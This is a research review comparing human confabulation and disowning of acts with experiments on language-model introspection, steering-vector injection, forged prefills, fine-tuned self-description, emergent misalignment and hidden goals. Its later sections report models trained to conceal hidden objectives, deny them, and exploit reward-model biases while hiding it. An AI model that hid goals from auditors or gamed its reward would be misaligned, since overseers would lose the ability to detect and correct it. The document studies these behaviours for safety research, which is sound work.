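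*If an engineer plants a matching state first, the model should claim the forced word.* Adding a vector for bread before the word appears could move "bread" from the bottom row of the table to the top. Wegner and Wheatley's conditions, that the thought must fit the act and come before it, suggest two controls. The model shouldn't claim "bread" if the engineer adds a vector for an unrelated word, or adds the bread vector only after the word appears. If it does in either case, the edit may just be making the model more agreeable. Lindsey reports the predicted pattern in some Claude models.

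*Odd circumstances, or a warning about tampering, should make disowning more common.* The word is equally probable in the second and third rows, but the model has more reason to suspect the researcher in the third. The human evidence for this is thin. Patients who knew about their electrodes still claimed stimulated desires as their own, and the clearest case of mistaken disowning is one person who disowned an urge to urinate after a sham stimulation. An experimenter should therefore give false warnings as well as true ones. If a warning only helps a model notice real edits, disowning should rise only in the trials with edits. If it works by raising suspicion, the model should also disown words that nobody forced.

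The experimenter would also need trials with an unusual prompt and no edit. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that if every trial is either edited or ordinary, "my activations were intervened on" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. A model that could detect only that its state was unusual would then appear to detect edits.

*We should expect a model to claim a lasting change to its preferences as its own.* Fine-tuning makes the words that express the new preference likely, so the model has no mismatch to notice between its words and its predictions. The human cases give this some support, because patients claimed stimulated happiness and new tastes as their own, though some people with long-term stimulators felt estranged from themselves. The prediction fails if a model keeps acting on the new preference but describes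 it as foreign when asked a neutral question. A model that says "I want this, and my training is the reason" would still support the prediction.

*The human cases predict that if a model can't access the cause of its output, it will give a plausible but false reason.* Barez and colleagues describe experiments that seem to show this. Researchers added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question, and models often switched to that answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a similar test, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its derivation included the value 0.8, which it had obtained by working backwards from the 4.

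But the hint in these experiments was in the text the model read, so it was not hidden the way P.S.'s instruction was. The models were more like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who could see where the stockings lay but denied that position mattered. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can exaggerate how often explanations are unfaithful. A test closer to P.S.'s case would use a vector, which leaves no trace in the text, to tip the model's choice between two equally good options, then ask the model why it chose as it did. The experimenter should offer "I don't know" as an answer, since split-brain patients sometimes gave it when the task reminded them of what they couldn't name. If models usually took that option, the prediction would fail.

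### Who has compared models with these patients?

Barez and colleagues compare a model's written reasoning with Gazzaniga's interpreter, though they call the analogy speculative and don't claim that models think like people. They argue that a language model does many calculations in parallel, while an explanation is a single sequence of steps, so the explanation may be a tidy story that hides how the model reached its answer. This is a good reason to expect explanations to leave things out, but a weaker reason to expect them to make things up, because a summary can be incomplete without being false.

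*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) calls such explanations a "structural analog of confabulation". The word "structural" limits the comparison to the form of the explanation and its lack of connection to the cause. The comparison does not extend to sincerity, because confabulating patients believe what they say, and nobody knows whether a language model believes anything.

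In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models could often tell that something had disturbed their activations but guessed wrongly what it was, most often guessing "apple". They liken this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which someone notices that something has happened and then fills in the content. If they are right, noticing an edit and explaining it are separate abilities, and a model could disown a planted thought while giving a false account of it.

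Language models have also been useful for thinking about people. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes that people decide by completing patterns, one step at a time, and cites split-brain patients as evidence. In this view, when patients are asked why they acted, they complete the story with whatever information reached the left hemisphere. P.S.'s answer about the chicken shed fits this account, but it fits Gazzaniga's interpreter equally well, so it can't show that brains and language models work alike.

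In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) examine a tool that turns a model's activations into English. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They compare the writing copy to P.S.'s left hemisphere, and relate it to the philosopher Peter Carruthers's view that we learn our own beliefs and intentions by interpreting ourselves much as we interpret other people.

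Šekrst and Geld also describe a limit to the parallel. A person interprets himself within the same skull as the processes he is interpreting, whereas the writing copy receives only one stored list of numbers after the event. They note that the choice-blindness researchers could catch false reports because they had an independent record of which face each participant had picked. An engineer who edits a model also has an independent record to check its reports against.

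### Where the comparison breaks down

A language model has no body, so it gets no signals from a limb to compare with an efference copy. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) observes that comparator accounts describe systems that already have a comparator, and warns that similarly worded reports can make the mechanisms behind them look similar. If a model and a patient both say "I didn't mean to", we can't conclude that both checked an output against a prediction.

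Still, a model has the information needed for such a check. At each step it calculates what word should come next, and at the following step it reads the word that did. Lindsey suggests that some models may compare the two using the stored results of the earlier calculation, though nobody designed them to. Geiping's experiments show that developers could train a similar ability deliberately. He trained models to answer questions about their own internal states, such as which of the network's specialised parts, called experts, had contributed most to processing a word. One of his models has 256 experts in each layer, so a guess would be right only once in 256 tries. He also trained models to report their strongest prediction at some point in the text, apart from the word that actually followed. The models could learn several such skills without losing other abilities. A model that could reliably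 recall its own predictions would be better able to say that a forced word was not its own, and perhaps less likely to invent a reason for it.

Editing a model can also disturb its report about the edit. A surgeon can stimulate the hand area and leave speech largely unaffected, but in a language model the same network produces both the act and the answer about it, so an injected vector may change the answer directly. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), researchers injected vectors into a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, at eight layers and five strengths, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The vectors pushed the model towards "yes", but did so just as strongly on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across the 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost perfectly correlated (*r* = 0.999). Without the unrelated questions,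 the model would have seemed to notice the edit.

A model may report its internal state accurately without monitoring it. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grows too large. The rule would often be right, but it wouldn't monitor anything the way people monitor their thoughts. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a weaker definition. They count a report as introspective if the internal state causes it, and they allow a model to infer the state by reading its own text, much as a woman recognises a shopping list by her handwriting. We can compare models with patients without choosing between these definitions, because patients' claims also mix feeling with inference. But under the weaker definition, a model could correctly claim a word as its own merely because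 it reads like something the model would write.

Training on human text is a more serious problem. Models learn from writing in which people apologise for slips, defend their choices and explain their motives, so a model could disown an odd word by imitating that writing, even with no access to its earlier calculations. Our predictions could then come true even if the model isn't built like us. The best protection is to keep the conversation identical and change only the activations. If the model claims "bread" as its own word when the vector is added and disowns it otherwise, imitation of human text can't be the whole explanation.

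*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) shows that a model's description of itself may contain little that is specific to that model. Models predicted their own behaviour in nine tests, including how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. Predictions made from a description of the situation barely tracked what the models did (*r* = 0.04). Predictions made after seeing the exact test questions were more accurate (*r* = 0.24), but answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" were at least as accurate (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves were more accurate still (0.35). Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders guessed the causes of people's behaviour about as well as the people themselves. A model's claim about its goals may therefore describe what AI assistants are generally like and miss a goal that only this model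 has.

Finally, a patient who feels estranged after brain stimulation remembers who she was before. A model doesn't remember being its earlier version in that way, so it has no earlier self to which a goal acquired in training could seem foreign. The goal is also part of the only system that can report whether it is foreign. We could count the earlier version as the model's former self, and engineers can put the same questions to both versions, but then the engineers are making the comparison.

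However, an edited model may still describe itself as it was before the edit. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour, the training improved some narrow self-predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the tuned models partly described how they used to behave. If the same happened with a goal, the model might pursue the new goal while describing the old one, neither claiming nor disowning the new goal. The closest human cases are Desmurget's premotor patients, who moved but firmly denied it.

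## Do models disown thoughts injected while they run?

Models usually fail to notice an injected thought. If the thought matches a word that someone else wrote into a model's turn, the model may claim the word as its own and give a reason for it. Both findings come from Lindsey's experiments on nine Claude models, of which Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

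Lindsey showed a model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall," and asked it to reply immediately with the word it thought of. He then filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually apologised and said it was an accident.

He then ran the same conversation again, but added the vector for bread to the activations on the sentence about the painting. When the model reached the question about the accident, its stored results from that sentence made it look as if it had been thinking about bread. This time it said it had meant the word. According to Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), it claimed to have been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after a line about a crooked painting, then backed away from this explanation. In another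 example, the model invented a more plausible reason and asserted it confidently.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random sentence-word pairs, at five injection strengths and many layers, and had another model judge whether each answer was an apology. In one control, he injected the vector for an unrelated word, to check that a disturbance alone wasn't enough to stop the apologies. In another, he injected the matching vector only after "bread" had appeared, on the line asking whether the word was an accident. Neither control had a similar effect.

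Injecting the vector reduced apologies significantly only at certain layers, with the largest effect slightly past the middle of the network. The drop was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, though many of the other models showed some. Lindsey compared the models by each one's biggest drop at any strength and layer, which makes the effect look larger in all of them. He also counted an answer as a claim if the model first said it had meant the word and then backed down, as it did with the short story. These choices make the size of the effect less certain than its direction.

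The result matches our second prediction and the human finding that a fitting urge or thought makes people claim an act. Wegner's conditions require both controls. P.S. gave his reason for standing up when someone asked for it, but Lindsey didn't ask the model for one. The model could have just answered "I meant it", but it volunteered its short story.

The planted state may not have been an intention. The vector was injected at the words about the painting, so it may have changed what the sentence seemed to be about instead of what the model had planned to say. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, but it might have done so correctly even if its associations with the sentence had shifted. Either way, the visible text was identical in both runs, so the model can't have based its answer on the text alone.

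### What does the model check?

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for the comparison inside the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and started its answer with "Haggis is". The model then had to report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. In the five subject areas where short openings reliably triggered detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

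The researchers then replaced the stored results for the user's question with those from a different question, "Describe haggis". The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In the reverse test, the model had freely chosen a food, and swapping in the results from the haggis question made it disown its own answer. The researchers produced such false reports in all eight areas they tried, though the best moment to make the swap varied.

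G. and Lindsey take this as evidence that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. Models of this kind do tend to settle on a topic before they write the first word. But the stored results also contain the question, so if the model was asked to describe haggis, an answer about haggis will seem normal whether or not it had planned one. The experiment shows that the model checks its answer against a record of what came before, but not how much of that record is a plan.

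The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer. So the model seems to do this check only when it has to report, much as people may work out afterwards whether they meant to do something.

Llama's predictions become less certain after surprising words. G. and Lindsey measured this uncertainty with entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible next word. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next word, and Llama's was lower when it read its own answers than when it read other models' answers to the same prompts. This resembles a comparator, but changing only the part of the activations that tracked surprise and uncertainty did not change the model's verdict about the prefill. Llama apparently uses one process to register unexpected words and another to answer questions about them.

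### Longer forgeries

Outside researchers can't inject vectors into the newest commercial models, but they can write part of the reply for some of them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used this method to test models including Claude Opus 4.5 in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They wrote 1,527 questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then forged text arguing for the other answer and asked the model whether the text was its own.

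Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of the forgeries, depending on where the researchers put them, and none of the text it had written itself. With the strongest prompting tried, it caught 95% of the forgeries placed in its reasoning. A model might well write a paragraph in favour of blockbusters, so we expect it to accept a forged one as its own more often than a stray "bread".

A model could also go back to its usual preference without saying that anyone had tampered with its text. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did only one of the two.

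| Where the forged text went | Disowned it but followed it | Claimed it but didn't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| The start of the reply | 28% | 12% |
| The model's reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| An earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

Style mainly affected whether models disowned the text, while a preference unlike their own mainly affected whether they followed it. So asking a model who wrote a text is a poor way to predict whether the model will act on it.

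Models also seem to confuse whether they wrote something with whether it is the sort of thing they do. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim successful work than failures, while Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. When the forged turns showed serious misconduct, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them, but the researchers had no genuine misconduct by the model for comparison, so it may have been rejecting the conduct without recognising the forgery. In one test, the software had left hidden formatting tags in the text. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them changed the results substantially.

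### Asking about the thought itself

Lindsey also told models that he could inject "thoughts" and would do so on half the trials, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. He used vectors for 50 random words.

A trial counted as a success only if the model's answer made sense, reported a thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injected thought, the ordinary versions of the Claude models never claimed to detect one. Each setting had only 50 trials, so the true success rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 33%, but 20% is well above the false-alarm rate.

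In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the vector for "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector had plainly affected its words, but the model denied the injection, much as Desmurget's premotor patients denied having moved. In another trial, the model began to deny an injection, used the word "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and then said that it did detect a thought. With very strong injections, the model sometimes adopted the concept as part of itself, as when the vector for "vegetables" made it say that "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

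Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration, is an earlier example of a model noticing a thought only after talking about it. Anthropic injected a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge into Claude, which then talked about the bridge incessantly but didn't seem aware of its obsession until it had mentioned the bridge repeatedly. It could have learned of the obsession from its own text, just as a patient with a long-term brain stimulator can infer from her gambling that something about her has changed. Lindsey therefore required a model to report an injected thought before naming it.

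The researcher's explanation helped, too. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept as something in its own processing.

A vector for bread can therefore lead a model to report a thought as foreign or to claim a foreign word as its own. In the first case, the researcher has warned the model about injections and asks whether one has happened. In the second, the model gets no warning and has to explain a word, and the planted thought provides an explanation. The two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms, because injecting at the layer that worked best for detecting thoughts had no effect in the "bread" experiment.

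### Noticing something but not what

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the detection test on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither did so in its control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). Both models were much worse at identifying the thought, naming the right concept in at most 14% of answers at any layer. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple".

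Some of these detections were false. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as that they had. Lederman and Mahowald then concentrated on layers where this happened less. Even at these layers, Qwen said 29% of the time at one setting that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time it answered yes to an absurd question about someone injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so some detection remains after correcting for a bias towards yes. Smaller models may show no detection after such a correction, as *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* found for Llama-3.1-8B.

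Lederman and Mahowald also replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept word, so that a word such as "Bread" appeared in its turn for no reason. This raised detection by up to 11.4 percentage points in Qwen and correct naming of the concept by up to 17.7. It caused no false alarms when nothing was injected. The models seem to have used the visible word to work out what the disturbance was about, much as P.S. used the chicken claw he had seen to explain why he had pointed to a shovel.

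A model can also register an injection internally and deny it in words. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. The model normally denied the injection, but when the researchers translated each layer's activations into the words those activations favoured, they found clear signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. After they gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of injections, up from 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

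This bears on our third prediction, about warnings of tampering. False alarms hardly rose, so the document didn't merely make the model report tampering more often whether or not it had occurred. But a model can infer from a document about introspection what answer the experimenter hopes for, and the document may have made the model more willing to report what it had already detected.

### Why is the usual answer "no"?

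*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection of injected thoughts in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to two groups of features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can isolate and switch off. Features in the first group become more active as an injection gets stronger, and different concepts activate different ones. They suppress the second group, which otherwise pushes the model to answer no. The model therefore detects a thought when it disturbs the activations enough to overcome this default, which in cue-weighting terms is a strong prior that nothing has happened.

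Before its training as an assistant, the model had no such default. It claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one. To find out which part of the later training makes the difference, the researchers used another open model, OLMo. Training it on examples of good answers didn't help, but direct preference optimisation did. This method teaches the model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. After 5,000 such pairs, correct detections exceeded false alarms by 14.4 percentage points. When the researchers trained the model only on the preferred answers, false alarms exceeded correct detections by 13.5 points.

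Training also seems to make models hide some of what they detect. The researchers suspected that assistants learn to deny having thoughts, so they removed a direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. How often a model reports injected thoughts therefore depends on what its developers have taught it to say about itself as well as on what it can detect. This makes Opus 4.1's 20% rate hard to interpret, and it would be risky to conclude that nobody had tampered with a model because it reported nothing.

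### Training models to notice

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to report whether someone had injected a vector and what concept it represented. The best model, a version of Qwen 2.5, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts not used in the training, up from 7.9% before the training. It named the concept in 71.2% of them and gave no false alarms.

They explain why detection should be learnable by treating the injection as a signal and the ordinary variation in activations as noise. For a vector *v* injected at strength *α*, the signal-to-noise ratio is

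SNR = *α* √(*v*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *v*),

where Σ describes how the activations normally vary from one prompt to another. Doubling the strength doubles the ratio. An injection is also easier to detect if it pushes the activations in a direction in which they rarely vary. In Gemma 2 9B, detection was near zero below a strength of 1 and above 90% at 2.

The trained detectors worked only on vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as those in the training examples. They detected almost none of the vectors made by quite different methods. A model that had passed its tests could therefore still miss a vector made by an unfamiliar method.

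Noticing an injection didn't help models resist it. Rivera and Africa created vectors that pushed models towards a wrong answer to factual questions and measured how often the models gave that answer.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Steered to the wrong answer before | Steered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
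| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

All five became easier to steer. Part of the reason is that strong vectors had made the untrained models too incoherent to give the wrong answer clearly, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave it. Rivera and Africa also suggest that the signal behind the report doesn't feed back into the calculations that choose the answer. Delgado's patient likewise knew what was closing his hand but couldn't stop it.

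The training also made the larger Qwen model comply with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1% before. Rivera and Africa attribute this to fine-tuning in general, which can weaken a model's refusals even when the training is unrelated to refusal.

### A concept is not a goal

A vector for bread makes a model more likely to mention bread, but it doesn't make the model prefer bread to rice or look for ways to get some. When Opus 4.1 said it had meant to say "bread", it was claiming a word as its own rather than a goal. To claim a goal, a model would have to say it wanted some outcome, and we could check that by seeing whether it pursued the outcome when the topic changed.

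Lindsey lists preferences and behavioural tendencies among what researchers could inject next. In the nearest result he cites, a model made to favour risky choices using only a steering vector was still aware of the tendency. But a model that can describe its preference for risk hasn't necessarily claimed it as its own, since a person can describe a habit they regard as foreign.

Models might disown an injected goal less often than an injected concept, because a wish to please the user fits almost any conversation, while a thought about amphitheaters stands out in a conversation about something else. If Rivera and Africa's formula applies, such a wish would also be harder to detect, because a model's activations probably vary in that direction all the time. The "bread" experiment suggests that if the model's behaviour then fit the injected goal, the model would accept that behaviour as intended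 and might offer a reason for it.

To test this, an engineer could inject a vector for a preference the model doesn't normally have, such as always choosing the cheaper of two products. She would first check that its choices changed across many different questions, then ask whether it wanted to save money or felt pushed towards the cheaper product. She could compare its answers with those it gave when it was instructed in the prompt to save money, and with those it gave after she removed the vector but left its earlier choices in the conversation. If it still claimed the preference without the vector, it would be inferring that preference from its earlier choices.

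## Do models claim goals that training has put into them?

Models can often describe a tendency they picked up in fine-tuning, even when the training data never describes it. In 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned models on choices such as taking a gamble on a large prize over a smaller, certain one. The examples didn't label any option as risky. When asked about risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, in line with their training.

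Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (*Self-Interpretability*, 2025) point out that these models can't have copied the answer from their training data, which contained no sentence like "You are risk-seeking". They also couldn't have inferred it from earlier choices in the conversation, because there were none. Either the models had some access to their tendency to take risks, or learning to take risks also taught them to call themselves risk-takers.

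In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of Betley's set-ups with open models. The model they trained to take risks described itself correctly every time, and the one they trained to write insecure code did so in 85% of its answers.

In the third set-up, the model learned a game in which it had to get the user to say a certain word without saying it itself. When the researchers asked which word it wanted the user to say, its answers fitted the target 66% of the time for "ring" and 56% for "spring". The model came close to claiming a goal, because it said it wanted what it had learned to bring about. But by asking this, the researchers assumed that it wanted something, just as it was taken for granted in the question "What are you doing?" that Delgado's patient was doing something. The published tables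 also don't show how often an untrained model would have given the same answers.

### Macbeth's taste in flats

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report something more exact than "I like risk". They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. Each option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character chose whichever option had the higher score

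*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*o*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of attribute *i* and *o*ᵢ is the option's value on it. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −50, and ignores everything else. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 32, and one with 0.6 and 0.1 scores 43. He takes the second, although its ceilings are lower.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. They then estimated the models' weights from new choices, and the estimates closely matched the intended weights (*r* = 0.84 and 0.87). In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

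| Model | Match between reported weights and weights in use | Same questions to the model before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | −0.01 |

The weights were random, so the models couldn't have worked them out from common sense, and the untrained models' near-zero scores confirm this. Training the models to report the weights of half the characters raised the match between reported and actual weights for the other half to about 0.75. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the best result for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

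However, the prompts told the model to imagine that it was Macbeth. An actor can explain what Macbeth wants without wanting it, so the experiment shows that models can describe learned preferences, but not that they regard those preferences as their own. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models were introspecting.

### A preference made from one vector

Self-description may need very little machinery. Bozoukov and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights *W* and trains a small correction. For an input *x*, the layer's output becomes

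*h* = *Wx* + (*α*/*r*)*B*(*Ax*),

where *α* sets the strength of the correction and the rank *r* sets its size. At rank 1, *Ax* is a single number and *B* is a vector. The correction therefore always points in the same direction, and only its strength changes with the text. This is close to activation steering, and it was enough to produce the self-descriptions of risk-taking and insecure code.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that even a larger correction, of rank 64, acted along nearly one direction. It added nearly the same vector to Google's Gemma 3 12B whether the text was a choice about risk or a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In a model they had trained to avoid risk, the vector promoted words such as "cautious" and "lowering".

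Wang and colleagues then trained a vector directly, without changing the weights. With the vector added, the model identified itself as risky or safe at least as accurately as the fine-tuned version did. They suggest that the vector strengthened a representation of risk that the model already had and that many parts of the network used.

If so, the same vector makes the model choose the gamble and say "risk" when someone asks about its character, and the model might also say that the user likes risk. An experimenter could check by asking about the user or another AI. Bozoukov and colleagues found that vectors for risk produced the expected answers about insecure code only about 20% of the time, so such a vector doesn't make a model claim every behavior it is asked about.

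Wang and colleagues also trained the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It learned to do this but couldn't reliably report that it had a trigger. We would expect this if self-description comes from strengthening one concept, because "I like risk" is an inaccurate description of a model that takes risks only when triggered.

### Models that say they are harmful

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) produced it by fine-tuning three sizes of GPT-4.1 on insecure code or on wrong answers to trivia questions. They then retrained the models on secure code or correct answers.

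At each stage, the researchers scored the models' answers to provocative questions, asked what the models would prefer in situations where harm was possible, and asked them to rate themselves. All scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most harmful, and were close to 0 before any fine-tuning.

| Latest training | Harm in answers | Harmful preferences | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
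| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, the self-ratings rose and fell with behaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.79. But after retraining on correct trivia, the models described themselves as nearly harmless while their answers were still fairly harmful. Most of this gap came from the two smaller models. The scoring may also explain some of it, because the researchers counted only the worst of ten answers to each provocative question.

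Other models do not acknowledge their new behaviour at all. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad material. They then gave each model a description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled. Models trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned one in 96 to 100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, or on bad security or legal advice, chose the aligned one every time. Yet when asked each test question ten times, the models trained on bad security or legal advice gave at least one harmful answer to more than 90% of the questions.

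The researchers also showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. The financial model picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its harmful ones only 14% of the time. It was wrong about what it would write, but it wasn't quite disowning the harmful answers, because nobody had told it that it wrote them. As we suspected when comparing models with patients, an edited model can act on a new tendency while describing the old one.

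A model can also claim bad behaviour without knowing anything about how it behaves. A model fine-tuned to play a malicious character will say, in character, that it is malicious. In another of Weckauff and colleagues' experiments, models that had first learned to claim consciousness rated themselves as more misaligned after training on bad advice, though the harmfulness of their behaviour barely changed.

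Some models keep their good opinion of themselves, perhaps because a habit of judging themselves favourably survives fine-tuning. Blandfort and Pawar found that models estimated a rate of harmful behaviour about 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for themselves than for AI agents in general. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) traces models' self-descriptions to their training and finds that most of the trained ones disappear without the usual chat format. These self-descriptions seem to belong to the assistant character, which training on insecure code might leave mostly intact.

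Weckauff and colleagues favour a similar idea. Their preliminary analysis found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment lie along nearly unrelated directions in the activations. But this was true of all their models, so it can't explain why only some of them called themselves misaligned.

### Is the model denying the goal or unaware of it?

A model that says it has no hidden goal may have learned to keep the goal secret, or it may be unable to put it into words. The clearest way to tell which is to ask the model before and after training it to keep the secret. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. When asked, these models often confessed readily. After the researchers trained them not to, they confessed much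 less often but kept the behaviours, so they could probably still have described them.

Sheshadri and colleagues take the early confessions as a sign that the models were aware of their behaviours. This is more convincing for the half of the models that learned from examples of the behaviour. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents reporting that a model called PRISM-4 behaved this way, and the researchers told each model that it was PRISM-4. These models could confess by repeating what they had read, without being aware of their own behaviour, and they did confess more readily than the others.

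When the researchers steered models with a vector meant to make them honest, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. An automated investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 22.3% of its attempts with this steering tool and in 35.5% without it.

If researchers can't question a model before its secrecy training, they can look for signs that it has the secret information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to answer as if its user were a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. On questions that depended on gender, it did about as well as a model without this training that had been told the user's gender. Starting the reply with words such as "My secret is:" was among the best ways to get a model to reveal its secret. Words related to women also appeared in the middle of the network while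 the model denied knowing the user's gender, though the published examples were chosen for clarity.

These tests show that the information is in the model, but not that the model could have reported it without the secrecy training. P.S. pointed to the shovel because half of his brain had seen snow, but he couldn't say so, even though nobody had taught him to hide it.

A model can fail to report a rule it has learned, even when nobody asked it to hide the rule. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a small Llama model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. After training, it left out all five for about 90% of dishes, up from 4%. Agarwal then asked what it would avoid that a traditional chef would use. It named an average of 0.16 of the five ingredients after training on examples and 0.07 after training by reward, compared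 with 0.48 before training.

Despite this apparent ignorance, the model could say which ingredients it *would* use, and these answers predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a guess based only on how often it avoided each ingredient. Training by reward had also made it worse at saying what a professional chef would use. It mentioned at least one of the banned ingredients for only 14% of dishes, down from 93%. The reward had penalised the words themselves, regardless of who was cooking, so the model may have had trouble listing ingredients such as garlic because it had learned not to write their names.

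Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, studied a simpler kind of denial. They put a hidden objective in GPT-4.1's instructions, such as booking only American Airlines flights, and told it to keep the objective confidential. It consistently denied having one. They then fine-tuned it on 770 short exchanges in which it admitted to factual mistakes or confirmed correct answers. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted to the objective, and it falsely claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. Unlike a goal stored in the weights, this objective was written in the instructions, where GPT-4.1 could read it, so only its willingness to disclose the objective had to change.

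In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to talk about such goals. They made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that made each version describe its own. They attached it to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. The model admitted to 2 of its 52 implanted behaviours without the add-on and 16 with it. Even with the add-on, it never said that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model.

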